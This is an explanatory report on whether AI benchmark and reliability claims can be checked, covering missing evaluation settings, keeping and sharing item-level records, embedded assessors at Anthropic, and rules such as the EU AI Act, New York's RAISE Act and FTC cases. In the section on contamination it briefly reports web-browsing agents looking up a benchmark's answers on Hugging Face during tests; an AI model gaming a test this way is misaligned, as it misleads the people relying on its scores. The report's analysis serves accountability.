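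Re-running everything would also be expensive. According to IBM Research, the archive's team estimates that reproducing the stored average scores would cost up to $370,000. That excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost much more.

### How often published results include the settings

Reuel and colleagues checked whether published results contain enough information to attempt a re-run. They combined the archive's records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. As of June 4, 2026, their collection held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure such as accuracy.

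For most tests, they looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, they also looked for details such as the test's plan and limits. 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one required setting, and every agent result lacked the plan and limits.

The audit also compared reports by developers and outsiders on the same 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' reports filled in none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' filled in 16.6%. But the audit covers only what reached the database. A developer may have described its settings in a footnote that the import software missed, so the gap could partly reflect how the results were imported.

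Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, usually someone other than the developer. Results that came only from developers were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and least common for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

Reuel and colleagues examined 181 groups of comparable scores published by several organisations. They flagged a disagreement in 94 groups (51.9%), where the scores differed by more than 5% of the measure's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

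The 51.9% doesn't mean that half of all published scores are wrong. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and two sound tests of a 90% reliable agent on separate sets of 200 tasks would differ by more than 5 points about one time in ten. The 181 groups are also a small and unrepresentative part of the collection. In a sample of 200, the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right only 77.4% of the time, so some disagreements may be between scores on different tests. In one case, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

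The project's website now gives different figures. In November 2026, EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, listed 134,652 combinations and reported that 78% left at least one setup item undisclosed. The two headline figures use different definitions:

| | Paper, June 2026 | Website, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings checked | Temperature and maximum output length, with more for agents | Up to eight items, depending on the kind of run |
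| Combinations with something missing | 96.5% of 50,461 | 78% of 134,652 |
| Scores from different parties that diverge | 51.9% of 181 groups | 21%, with no number of groups given |

The new list is longer, but EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* explains that some items no longer apply to every test. For instance, a tester who scores a model by the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers doesn't have to report a temperature or an output limit. A tester can also meet a requirement by reporting any one of several related settings. The fall from 96.5% to 78% therefore isn't evidence that companies have begun to report more. The site's guide for policymakers still lists only about 3% of scores as having complete setup documentation, which fits the June definition. EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* advises readers to cite the snapshot date with any figure, and they should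 cite the definition too.

### Changes of setup between releases

Even when a developer publishes its settings, it may change them from one release to the next. Anthropic's tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, are a well-documented example:

| Model | Anthropic's test setup |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
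| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, no planning tool, reasoning mode off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same setup, averaged over 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning mode on, averaged over 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 runs |

Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks and, where it gave details, averaged four runs. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3. OpenAI also changed how it reported AIME results. It took a majority vote of 64 answers for o1 and of 8 for o3, but for GPT-5 it apparently dropped the vote and let the model use tools.

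Averaging more runs makes a score more precise but doesn't raise it on average, while omitting tasks can raise or lower it. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks has solved 334 of them, so its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. If the developers published a verdict for every task, readers could recompute the scores on the tasks that all the scores cover. But recomputing can't correct for a change of tools or reasoning mode, so someone has to run the older model under the new setup while that model is still available.

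Developers may have good reasons to use a new setup, since they train models to work well with particular tools and a better tool may be part of the product. But it is misleading for a company to credit the whole improvement to the model. Suppose release 3.2 of the shop's agent scored 90% with a limit of ten turns, and release 3.3 scores 93% with a limit of twenty. If release 3.2 also scores 93% with twenty turns, the results are no evidence that the update improved the agent, and the shop could have had the same gain by raising the limit.

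### Whether exact repetition is worth having

Repeating a test exactly proves little about reliability. If the company serves the agent with deterministic software and gets the same 200 outputs again, it confirms its record of the outputs and settings but learns nothing new about how often the agent fails. *Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and argues against deterministic output as a goal. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs with random sampling, reported with error bars, for testers with the resources for them, and 32-bit numbers for those who report a single run at temperature zero. For a shop deciding whether to deploy the agent, a test on several hundred of its own recent requests would be more useful than an exact repeat of the company's test.

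But a fresh test can measure only an agent that is still available. Suppose the shop discovers in December that release 3.2 overpaid customers in September, and the company has since withdrawn that release. Testing its replacement won't show whether the September claim was true. If the company kept the original test outputs, the shop can re-score them with a grader that looks for overpayments. If the outputs contain overpayments, the company's grader missed them. If they don't, the shop's requests may have differed from the test tasks, or the agent may have changed after the test. Without the outputs, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

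The company produced the stored outputs, and might have altered them or left out bad runs. While the release is still available, an auditor could check the outputs by repeating part of the test exactly. The auditor could choose 20 of the 200 tasks at random, re-run them on deterministic software with the saved database and the same simulated customer messages, and compare the new outputs with the stored ones character by character. If the company had altered 20 of the 200 outputs, this sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The company would have to use the same deterministic software for the original test, which it can't do if a commercial provider runs the model on its own servers. In that case, the auditor would have to compare success rates, which could expose a largely invented file but probably not a few altered outputs.

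## Arguments for and against keeping and disclosing item records

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, asked everyone who publishes results from an AI test to release the outcome on every item, along with the items, the labels and anything else they recorded, such as response times or a trace of the system's steps. A 2018 analysis cited in the article found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full.

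Their case, with some additions from later writers, reduces to four premises:

1. A claim deserves trust only if other people could discover that it is false.
2. Many errors in a reliability claim show up only in the item records.
3. Often nobody can regenerate those records later.
4. Keeping them costs little.

It follows that a company should keep the records behind its claim and show them to someone else. Burnell and colleagues go further and ask for the records to be published. The premises alone don't require publication, since giving one outside auditor access to the records might be enough.

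### Testing the premises

Suppose the shop believes that 70% of claims like the company's are true, and that this one has stood for a year without anyone refuting it. What that year is worth depends on q, the chance that someone would have exposed the claim by now if it were false. Assuming that nobody refutes true claims,

P(true, given no refutation) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − q))

If nobody could have checked the claim, q is 0 and the shop's confidence in it should stay at 70%. If a false claim had a 50% chance of being exposed, the shop's confidence should rise to 82%, and at a 90% chance it should rise to 96%.

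People sometimes trust claims they can't check because the seller has a good record or offers a guarantee. If the company selling a refund system promised to repay the shop for every wrong refund, the shop would worry less about the failure rate. But the guarantee covers only the failures that the shop notices, and customers rarely report an overpayment. A good record is also weak evidence unless someone checked the earlier claims. Buyers therefore don't have to check every claim themselves, but someone, at some point, needs a practical way to catch a false one, such as item records or a fresh test.

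The wrong answer keys, lost answers and corrupt successes described earlier strongly support the premise that many errors show up only in item records. Burnell and colleagues add the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. A company could reveal a gap like that with a small table, without releasing any records. But the company would then choose the groups, and the table could include only groups that somebody had thought of.

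In another of their examples, an AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found, and its developers couldn't easily explain why. Finding these misses required comparing the system's results with the radiologists' for the same patients. In a third case, an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses and ships was relying on backgrounds and on watermarks that named the photo's source. Someone had to examine individual images to discover this.

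Item records can't show how the agent would handle a kind of request that the test left out, and they provide only suggestive evidence of contamination.

Whether a company can regenerate its records depends mainly on who runs the model. The shop's agent relies on a commercial provider, which may change or retire the model, so the agent's outputs from September probably can't be regenerated. Records of real use can never be regenerated, because each customer has the conversation only once.

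Item records are cheap to store, even for agents. If each of the 2,000 runs in the shop's test used a million tokens, far more than a ten-turn conversation about a refund needs, the transcripts would total about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

Item records are cheap to keep, but the labour of preparing them for other people may be expensive. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that the outputs already exist once a test is over, so nobody has to run the model again. The files still have to be converted to a common format, checked and uploaded, though shared software can do part of that. The paper concedes that an archive of many companies' results needs lasting funding and coordination, but an audit of one claim needs no archive. A company that tests on real conversations must also remove its customers' names and addresses before outsiders read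 the records.

### Objections to letting others see the records

**Contamination.** Developers gather training text from the public web, so a model may learn the answers to any test that appears there. An agent with a browser can look them up during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which web-browsing agents went to the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Publishing the system's outputs can be as harmful as publishing the answer key, since the correct outputs contain the answers.

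The OpenEval team replies that secrecy also causes problems. A developer who doesn't know which items exist can't filter them out of its training data, and outsiders who can't see item results can't investigate a suspicious score. This argument works for developers who want to avoid contamination but is much weaker for those who don't care.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, the international network of government testing bodies, warns that anything public is difficult to keep out of training data. Testers can plant "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text that help them detect a leaked test, but these don't solve the problem. A developer can also use a released test to generate similar questions and train on those. The network therefore thinks that testers must withhold a large proportion of their items to reduce the risk substantially,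 though it says the right amount is still under debate.

The network has the stronger argument on this point, but the objection concerns future tests. Publishing the September tasks in December does not affect the September score, so the company can release tasks that it has stopped using. It can also release much about its current test without the text of any task. A numbered list of verdicts, with the type of request and the customer scenario behind each, is enough to recompute the score, correct for clusters and measure churn against the next release.

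**Hazardous content.** A test of whether a model helps people build weapons may contain questions and answers about how to build them. The AAIMES Network would withhold such datasets, along with the details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, which it compares to a playbook. It wants testers to describe instead how they made and validated the items, with metadata and perhaps some invented examples. Vetted parties could see the rest. The shop has a smaller version of this problem, since a transcript in which a customer talks the agent into an improper refund would be as useful to other fraudsters as to an auditor.

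Item records can expose personal data, because real requests include names, addresses and purchases. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy will sometimes prevent a release, but they note that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing data despite harder privacy problems. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising transcripts and restricting who can read them. Anonymising can fail, because the date, the town and an unusual purchase may identify a customer even without a name. The company can avoid most of this difficulty by testing with invented customers.

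Disclosing transcripts may expose trade secrets. A transcript may show the agent's hidden instructions and the design of its tools, and a competitor could train a model on the agent's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to raise this objection, but still think the public should expect logs behind the test scores in a model release, with restricted access where necessary. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, three tests of agents, have begun to release logs, so the objection doesn't always prevent disclosure. It is stronger for a company whose instructions and tools are most of what it sells.

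**Legal exposure.** If the agent paid the wrong customers during testing, the stored transcripts could help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the fault before it sold the product. A cautious lawyer might advise deleting them. Burnell and colleagues describe a milder worry among researchers that others will find flaws in their systems or publish an analysis first. Customers need not accept secrecy just because a company wants to hide a real fault. But honest companies may also have to defend a sound product against a lawsuit based on a few odd transcripts. If only companies that keep records can lose such cases, the law gives companies a reason not to keep them, which is partly why some legislators require retention.

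Someone can accept all the premises about item records and still consider them a waste of time, because in a fresh test the shop picks the tasks and the grader, so the company's honesty hardly matters. This objection is mostly right for decisions about deployment.

But whoever runs the fresh test makes a new claim, and its grader may also overlook payments to the wrong customer, so the argument for keeping records applies to that test too. Repetition is also a poor way to check claims about rare failures. A test with 300,000 trials might support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, but no single shop would repeat it, and fifty shops checking separately would have to pay for it fifty times. With the records, all fifty could rely on one audit of the original test.

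Most of these objections concern publication:

| Objection | Keeping the records | Showing them to an auditor | Publishing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Almost no risk | Small, if the auditor trains no models | Serious for tests still in use |
| Hazardous content | Theft | Small, with vetting | Serious |
| Personal data | Theft or misuse by staff | Moderate | Serious and hard to undo |
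| Trade secrets | Theft | Moderate, and a contract can limit it | Serious |
| Labour | Small | Moderate | Largest |
| Legal exposure | Present | Present | Greatest |

The only strong arguments against keeping records at all concern personal data and legal exposure. The company could delete customers' conversations after a year and keep the amounts, dates and verdicts. That would protect the customers, but nobody could then check whether the agent had misled them.

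The AAIMES Network similarly distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer, who may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Its default is to maximise transparency, but its minimum list for evaluators covers the test's purpose and method, the model's specifications, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and conflicts of interest. The list doesn't include item-by-item results, so a company could meet the minimum and still leave a reader unable to recompute its score.

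### Patterns found after the event

Critics can misuse records too. With the item results in hand, a critic can sort the failures by currency, language, product, time of day and so on until something looks bad. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging a difference that is only luck. If the critic makes 20 independent checks and the agent has no real weak spot, the chance of at least one false alarm is

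1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Suppose every task has the same 10% chance of failure, and a critic sorts the company's 200 tasks into 20 groups of ten. There is a 77% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 30% or more. A report that the agent "fails on three in ten requests about shoes" might therefore reflect only chance.

An accusation from such a critic is weak evidence. Suppose critics find some fault in 64% of sound claims and 90% of unsound ones. If the shop starts 70% confident in the company's claim, a critic's finding should lower its confidence only to 62%.

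Critics can also choose the rules after seeing the results, for example by counting a handover to staff as a failure if they dislike the company but not if they like it. The company has the same freedom when it picks which figures to advertise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from METR's study of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. Someone who saw all these results and reported only one could claim almost no change or nearly a tripling.

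Disclosing item records also exposes a company to criticism that a competitor can unfairly avoid by publishing only an average. The more open company may lose sales unless buyers count missing records against a seller.

Burnell and colleagues address part of the problem by recommending large and varied sets of items, statistical corrections for multiple comparisons and, where possible, a decision in advance about which features matter. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of checks. With 20 checks, the threshold for each becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5%. However, this also makes a real weakness in a small group much harder to detect.

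If an auditor reads 180 recorded successes and finds eight payments to the wrong customer, those eight are errors however many places the auditor looked, so the finding needs no statistical correction. Chance becomes a concern when someone generalises from the records, for example by saying that the agent confuses customers more often in the evening.

In preregistration, the tester deposits a dated plan before seeing any results. The plan states the tasks, the definition of failure, the groups to compare and the threshold for each comparison. Readers can then distinguish planned comparisons from those added later. The plan binds the company as much as its critics. If it counts a crash as a failure, the company can't quietly drop ten crashed tasks from the total.

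However, critics can't preregister a pattern they don't expect, and many of the most useful discoveries in item records have been unexpected. They can instead treat a pattern found during a search as a lead and test it on data that played no part in finding it. For the requests about shoes, the critic could run 40 new ones and agree beforehand that eight or more failures will confirm the weakness. If the true failure rate is 10%, the test will reach that threshold by chance about 4% of the time. If the rate is 30%, it will do so about 94% of the time. When fresh runs are impossible, the critic can search half of the stored records and keep the other half unopened for the confirmation, though both samples will be smaller.

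### What each form of access can prove

Between a locked file and a public one there are several arrangements, and they establish different things.

An auditor can ask for a random sample of the records. In the earlier example, eight of the agent's 180 recorded successes were payments to the wrong customer. If the auditor draws 60 of the 180 at random, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of the eight. The auditor has to select the sample, because a company that picks its own examples will pick good ones. Even a random sample can't reveal errors in runs that the company left out of the file.

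A cryptographic commitment lets an auditor detect later changes to the file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns any file into a 64-character string. Changing a single verdict changes the string completely, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The company publishes the string on the day it makes its claim. An auditor who sees the file a year later can recompute the string and compare it with the published one.

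The company can commit to all 200 records and later reveal only some of them. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string remains. To prove that a record belongs to the set, the company shows it together with the eight other strings needed to recompute the final one. Before hashing, it should add a secret random number to each record. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short hidden record by hashing every possibility.

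If the auditor draws the sample after the company has published the string, the company can't improve the chosen records, but the file it committed to may still be misleading. For example, the company could run the test three times and commit only to the best result, which for the erratic agent would raise the expected score from 90% to almost 92%. If the company had preregistered its plan, doing this would break its word, and an auditor could prevent it by supplying the tasks on the day of the test.

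An embargo delays publication of the item records until the items are no longer needed for testing. OpenEval suggests a fixed period, such as one evaluation cycle, announced in advance. Everyone can eventually check the claim, but too late for a shop that bought the agent during the embargo. The company may still be more careful if it knows that others will be able to check its claim.

The same team proposes verified access, in which researchers register, agree to terms of use and, where necessary, prove their identity. This lets many people with different interests examine the records, though other readers have to rely on what those people are allowed to report. The team also suggests keeping part of a test hidden. If a later release of a system does much better on the published tasks than on equally hard hidden ones, it may have learned the published ones. The team admits that these safeguards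 have not yet been shown to work in practice.

| Arrangement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample drawn by an auditor | A limit on the share of wrong verdicts in the file | Whether the file is complete and genuine |
| Cryptographic commitment | That nobody has changed the file since a given date | Whether it was accurate on that date |
| Embargo | Everything publication can, after a delay | Whether buyers could rely on the claim in the meantime |
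| Verified access | What the approved readers find and may report | Whether other readers would agree |
| Embedded assessor | How the claim compares with internal records, including abandoned tests | Whether the assessor judged well |

For the shop, a commitment followed by a random sample would probably be enough. It would cost the company little and reveal no more than 60 transcripts, to one person under contract.

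### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor works inside the company and can see material that no single file contains. Anthropic adopted this arrangement in late 2026. The assessor mostly checks claims about danger or the pace of research, but claims about reliability are hard to check for the same reasons.

Outside evaluators previously had much less information. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams use their own methods to test early versions of its models before release. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from background knowledge and from what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could run a few tests of its own over ten business days. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it.

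In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company chose assessors over publication because some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company wants evaluators to see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

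A study that METR published on November 5, 2026 shows what outsiders can learn from a company's internal data and what readers still have to take on trust. According to Lorica, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

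METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so a reader knows roughly what is missing. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader might reach a different conclusion from it.

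Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apart from the cases it notes, METR reported no redactions that were important to its conclusions.

The assessors' access revealed information that the public could not have found. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of 2. A private version, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it omitted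 most of the uncertainty and how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low but concluded, unlike Anthropic, that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Critics doubt that assessors of this kind are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the six arrived, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

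Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but the criteria don't cover friendship. METR's disagreement about the warning threshold is some evidence that it will contradict its host, and better evidence than agreement would have been, since a captured assessor would also agree. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove them.

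Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would help most where the most evidence is redacted, because outsiders could run them on released models without seeing any of the confidential evidence.

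## What laws and reporting standards require

The shop could demand the company's item records in its contract. Otherwise it has to rely on what the law requires the company to keep and disclose, which depends on the kind of AI the company sells and where.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its most detailed duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. A refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but a tool that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, so suppose the company also sells one.

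No provider has to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products, but National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing both dates came into force on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance.

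Once the duties apply, the European Commission's *Article 15* will require the provider to declare the tool's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the instructions must also state the intended purpose, any known circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, the tool's performance for specific groups of people.

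These instructions would include much of what a checkable reliability claim needs, such as the tasks, the conditions and the success rate. But neither article mentions a confidence level or the number of test cases. A provider could declare 90% accuracy after 20 test cases or after 20,000, and an employer reading the instructions might not be able to tell which.

The evidence behind the figure belongs in the technical documentation, which the provider must write before selling the tool. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's version, the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, an explanation of why the metrics are appropriate, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

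The Act doesn't define "test log", so it is unclear whether this requirement covers item records. An engineer might expect an entry for each test case, with the input, the output and the verdict. A provider might argue that a list of test dates, versions and total scores is enough. The first reading better fits the documentation's purpose, which is to help authorities assess compliance, because they can't check an accuracy figure against a list of totals. The delayed technical standards may settle the question. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form, which could require less.

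The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. National authorities can demand it if they give reasons, and they must keep it confidential. The employer who bought the tool has no equivalent right under these articles, so it sees the declared accuracy but cannot compare that figure with the test logs.

Separate rules cover records of real use. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. If an applicant discovers after eight months that the tool may have wrongly rejected her, the log of her case may be gone, although the provider must still have its test documentation.

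The Act leaves the contents of these logs fairly open, except for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Logs from those systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use them to look for false matches. But the logs don't have to include the input data from searches that found no match, and without it the auditor couldn't look for people the system had missed.

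### The EU code of practice

Different rules apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the language model inside the shop's agent, and the 2026 postponement doesn't affect those rules. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, but a developer that doesn't sign it still has to satisfy the Act another way.

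The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions a "lack of performance reliability" only as a possible source of such risks, so a developer doesn't have to report, for example, how often its model gets refunds wrong.

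The code comes closer than the other instruments here to requiring item records for the risks it covers. Before a model goes on the market, the developer must write a Model Report with all the test results relevant to understanding those risks. The report must describe the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

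Five samples let an expert see what a test involves and notice gross faults, such as a broken tool or a model that refuses every request. They are a weak check on a score. In the earlier example, eight of the agent's 180 recorded successes were payments to the wrong customer. Five successes drawn at random would have a 21% chance of including at least one of the eight, compared with 96% for a sample of 60. If an expert finds nothing wrong in five random runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty runs is 45%, because

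(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask for a "sufficiently large" number of further samples. That makes the provision much stronger, but it has three gaps. The developer draws the samples, and the code doesn't specify how to prove they are random. The samples must include inputs and outputs but need not include the grader's verdicts, so the Office may have to apply the scoring method itself. The code also doesn't explicitly require developers to store the outputs from which they would draw later samples. Its ten-year retention period covers a "detailed description" of the tests, including their results, so a developer could keep that description, delete the outputs and be unable to provide further samples.

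The code also requires tests to be rigorous, meaning valid and reproducible. Its glossary gives examples of ways to show this that a developer can choose from, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, inspection of transcripts, and reports of agreement between human raters.

Signatories to the code must generally also let qualified outsiders test the model. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, twice as long as METR had to test Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers can't store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep test items out of training data.

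The AI Office receives the full Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A developer has to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, so an outside reader may never see the five samples.

### New York's RAISE Act

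New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also covers developers of the most powerful models, and its original version contained an unusually direct rule about test records. That version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), became law on December 19, 2025. Lawmakers then replaced the whole text with an amended version, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The main differences appear in the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*:

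| | Signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Those with a frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |
| Test records | Specific tests and results, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure | No equivalent clause in the transparency requirements |
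| Retention | While the model is in use, plus five years | Five years for information redacted from published documents |
| Publication | A redacted safety protocol | A safety framework, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Access for officials | The safety protocol, with redactions only where federal law requires them | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months |
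| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The December version had stricter rules for keeping records than for disclosing them. It gave state officials a right to see the safety protocol, but its access provisions didn't mention the test records. A third party could have replicated a test from those records only if the developer, or perhaps a court, had released them.

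The clause also called for enough detail to replicate the testing procedure. A developer might have complied without keeping every output, by storing the test items, prompts, settings and scoring code with the overall results. An auditor could then have rerun the test while the model was available, but couldn't have re-scored the original answers. The Act didn't specify whether "test results" included results for each item.

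The December version, which contained this duty, was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, only about a week before the governor signed its replacement. The New York State Senate's online statute book shows the amended version taking effect on January 1, 2027.

The amended Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which the first version didn't. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. That duty doesn't cover test outputs that never appeared in the document.

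The amended Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Test records would be some of the best evidence of whether a statement was false and whether this exception applies. Discarding them may make it harder for a developer to defend an honest statement and for the state to prove that a statement was false.

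### Two cases about advertised accuracy

Consumer-protection law applies much more widely, covering advertisements for ordinary products, including the shop's agent. Two American cases show what officials have asked for when they doubted a figure in a company's advertising.

The first concerned Pieces Technologies, which advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 for its summaries of patients' records. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company, alleging that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, and no court decided whether the figure was true.

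Under the settlement, Pieces must define any metric or benchmark it uses to market its generative AI and disclose how it calculated the result. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known limitations and give them enough documentation to monitor its products for inaccurate output.

The rate of severe hallucinations depends on which ones count as severe, and a narrow enough definition can produce almost any rate. A hospital that knows the method can ask whether the company had the roughly 300,000 failure-free trials needed to support the figure by testing alone. But the company can meet its duty to disclose a method without releasing any patient summaries or reviewers' verdicts, so the hospital might understand the calculation and still be unable to check it.

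The second case concerned Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, little better than tossing a coin if half the texts came from AI. According to the FTC, the developers of the underlying model had trained it for academic writing, but Workado marketed the tool for a much wider range of text.

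Even if the tool really had been 98% accurate on academic writing, a customer whose texts were 5% academic could have expected an overall accuracy of only

0.05 × 98% + 0.95 × 53% ≈ 55%

The FTC's final order of August 2025 allows Workado to make claims about the effectiveness of such products only if the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. Workado must also keep the evidence it relies on, which would include the supporting test data. The order therefore requires more record-keeping than the Texas settlement but less disclosure, because Pieces must explain its method to the public, while Workado must make its evidence available mainly to the FTC.

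Each settlement binds only the company that signed it, but a long-standing FTC policy requires other American advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The policy doesn't prescribe a format for the evidence, so the company selling the refund agent could rely on a spreadsheet of totals. Item records would make the 90% figure much easier to defend if the FTC later questioned it.

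### STREAM and NIST AI 800-2

Voluntary standards and guides go into more detail about what a test report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. NIST AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026, is a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models.

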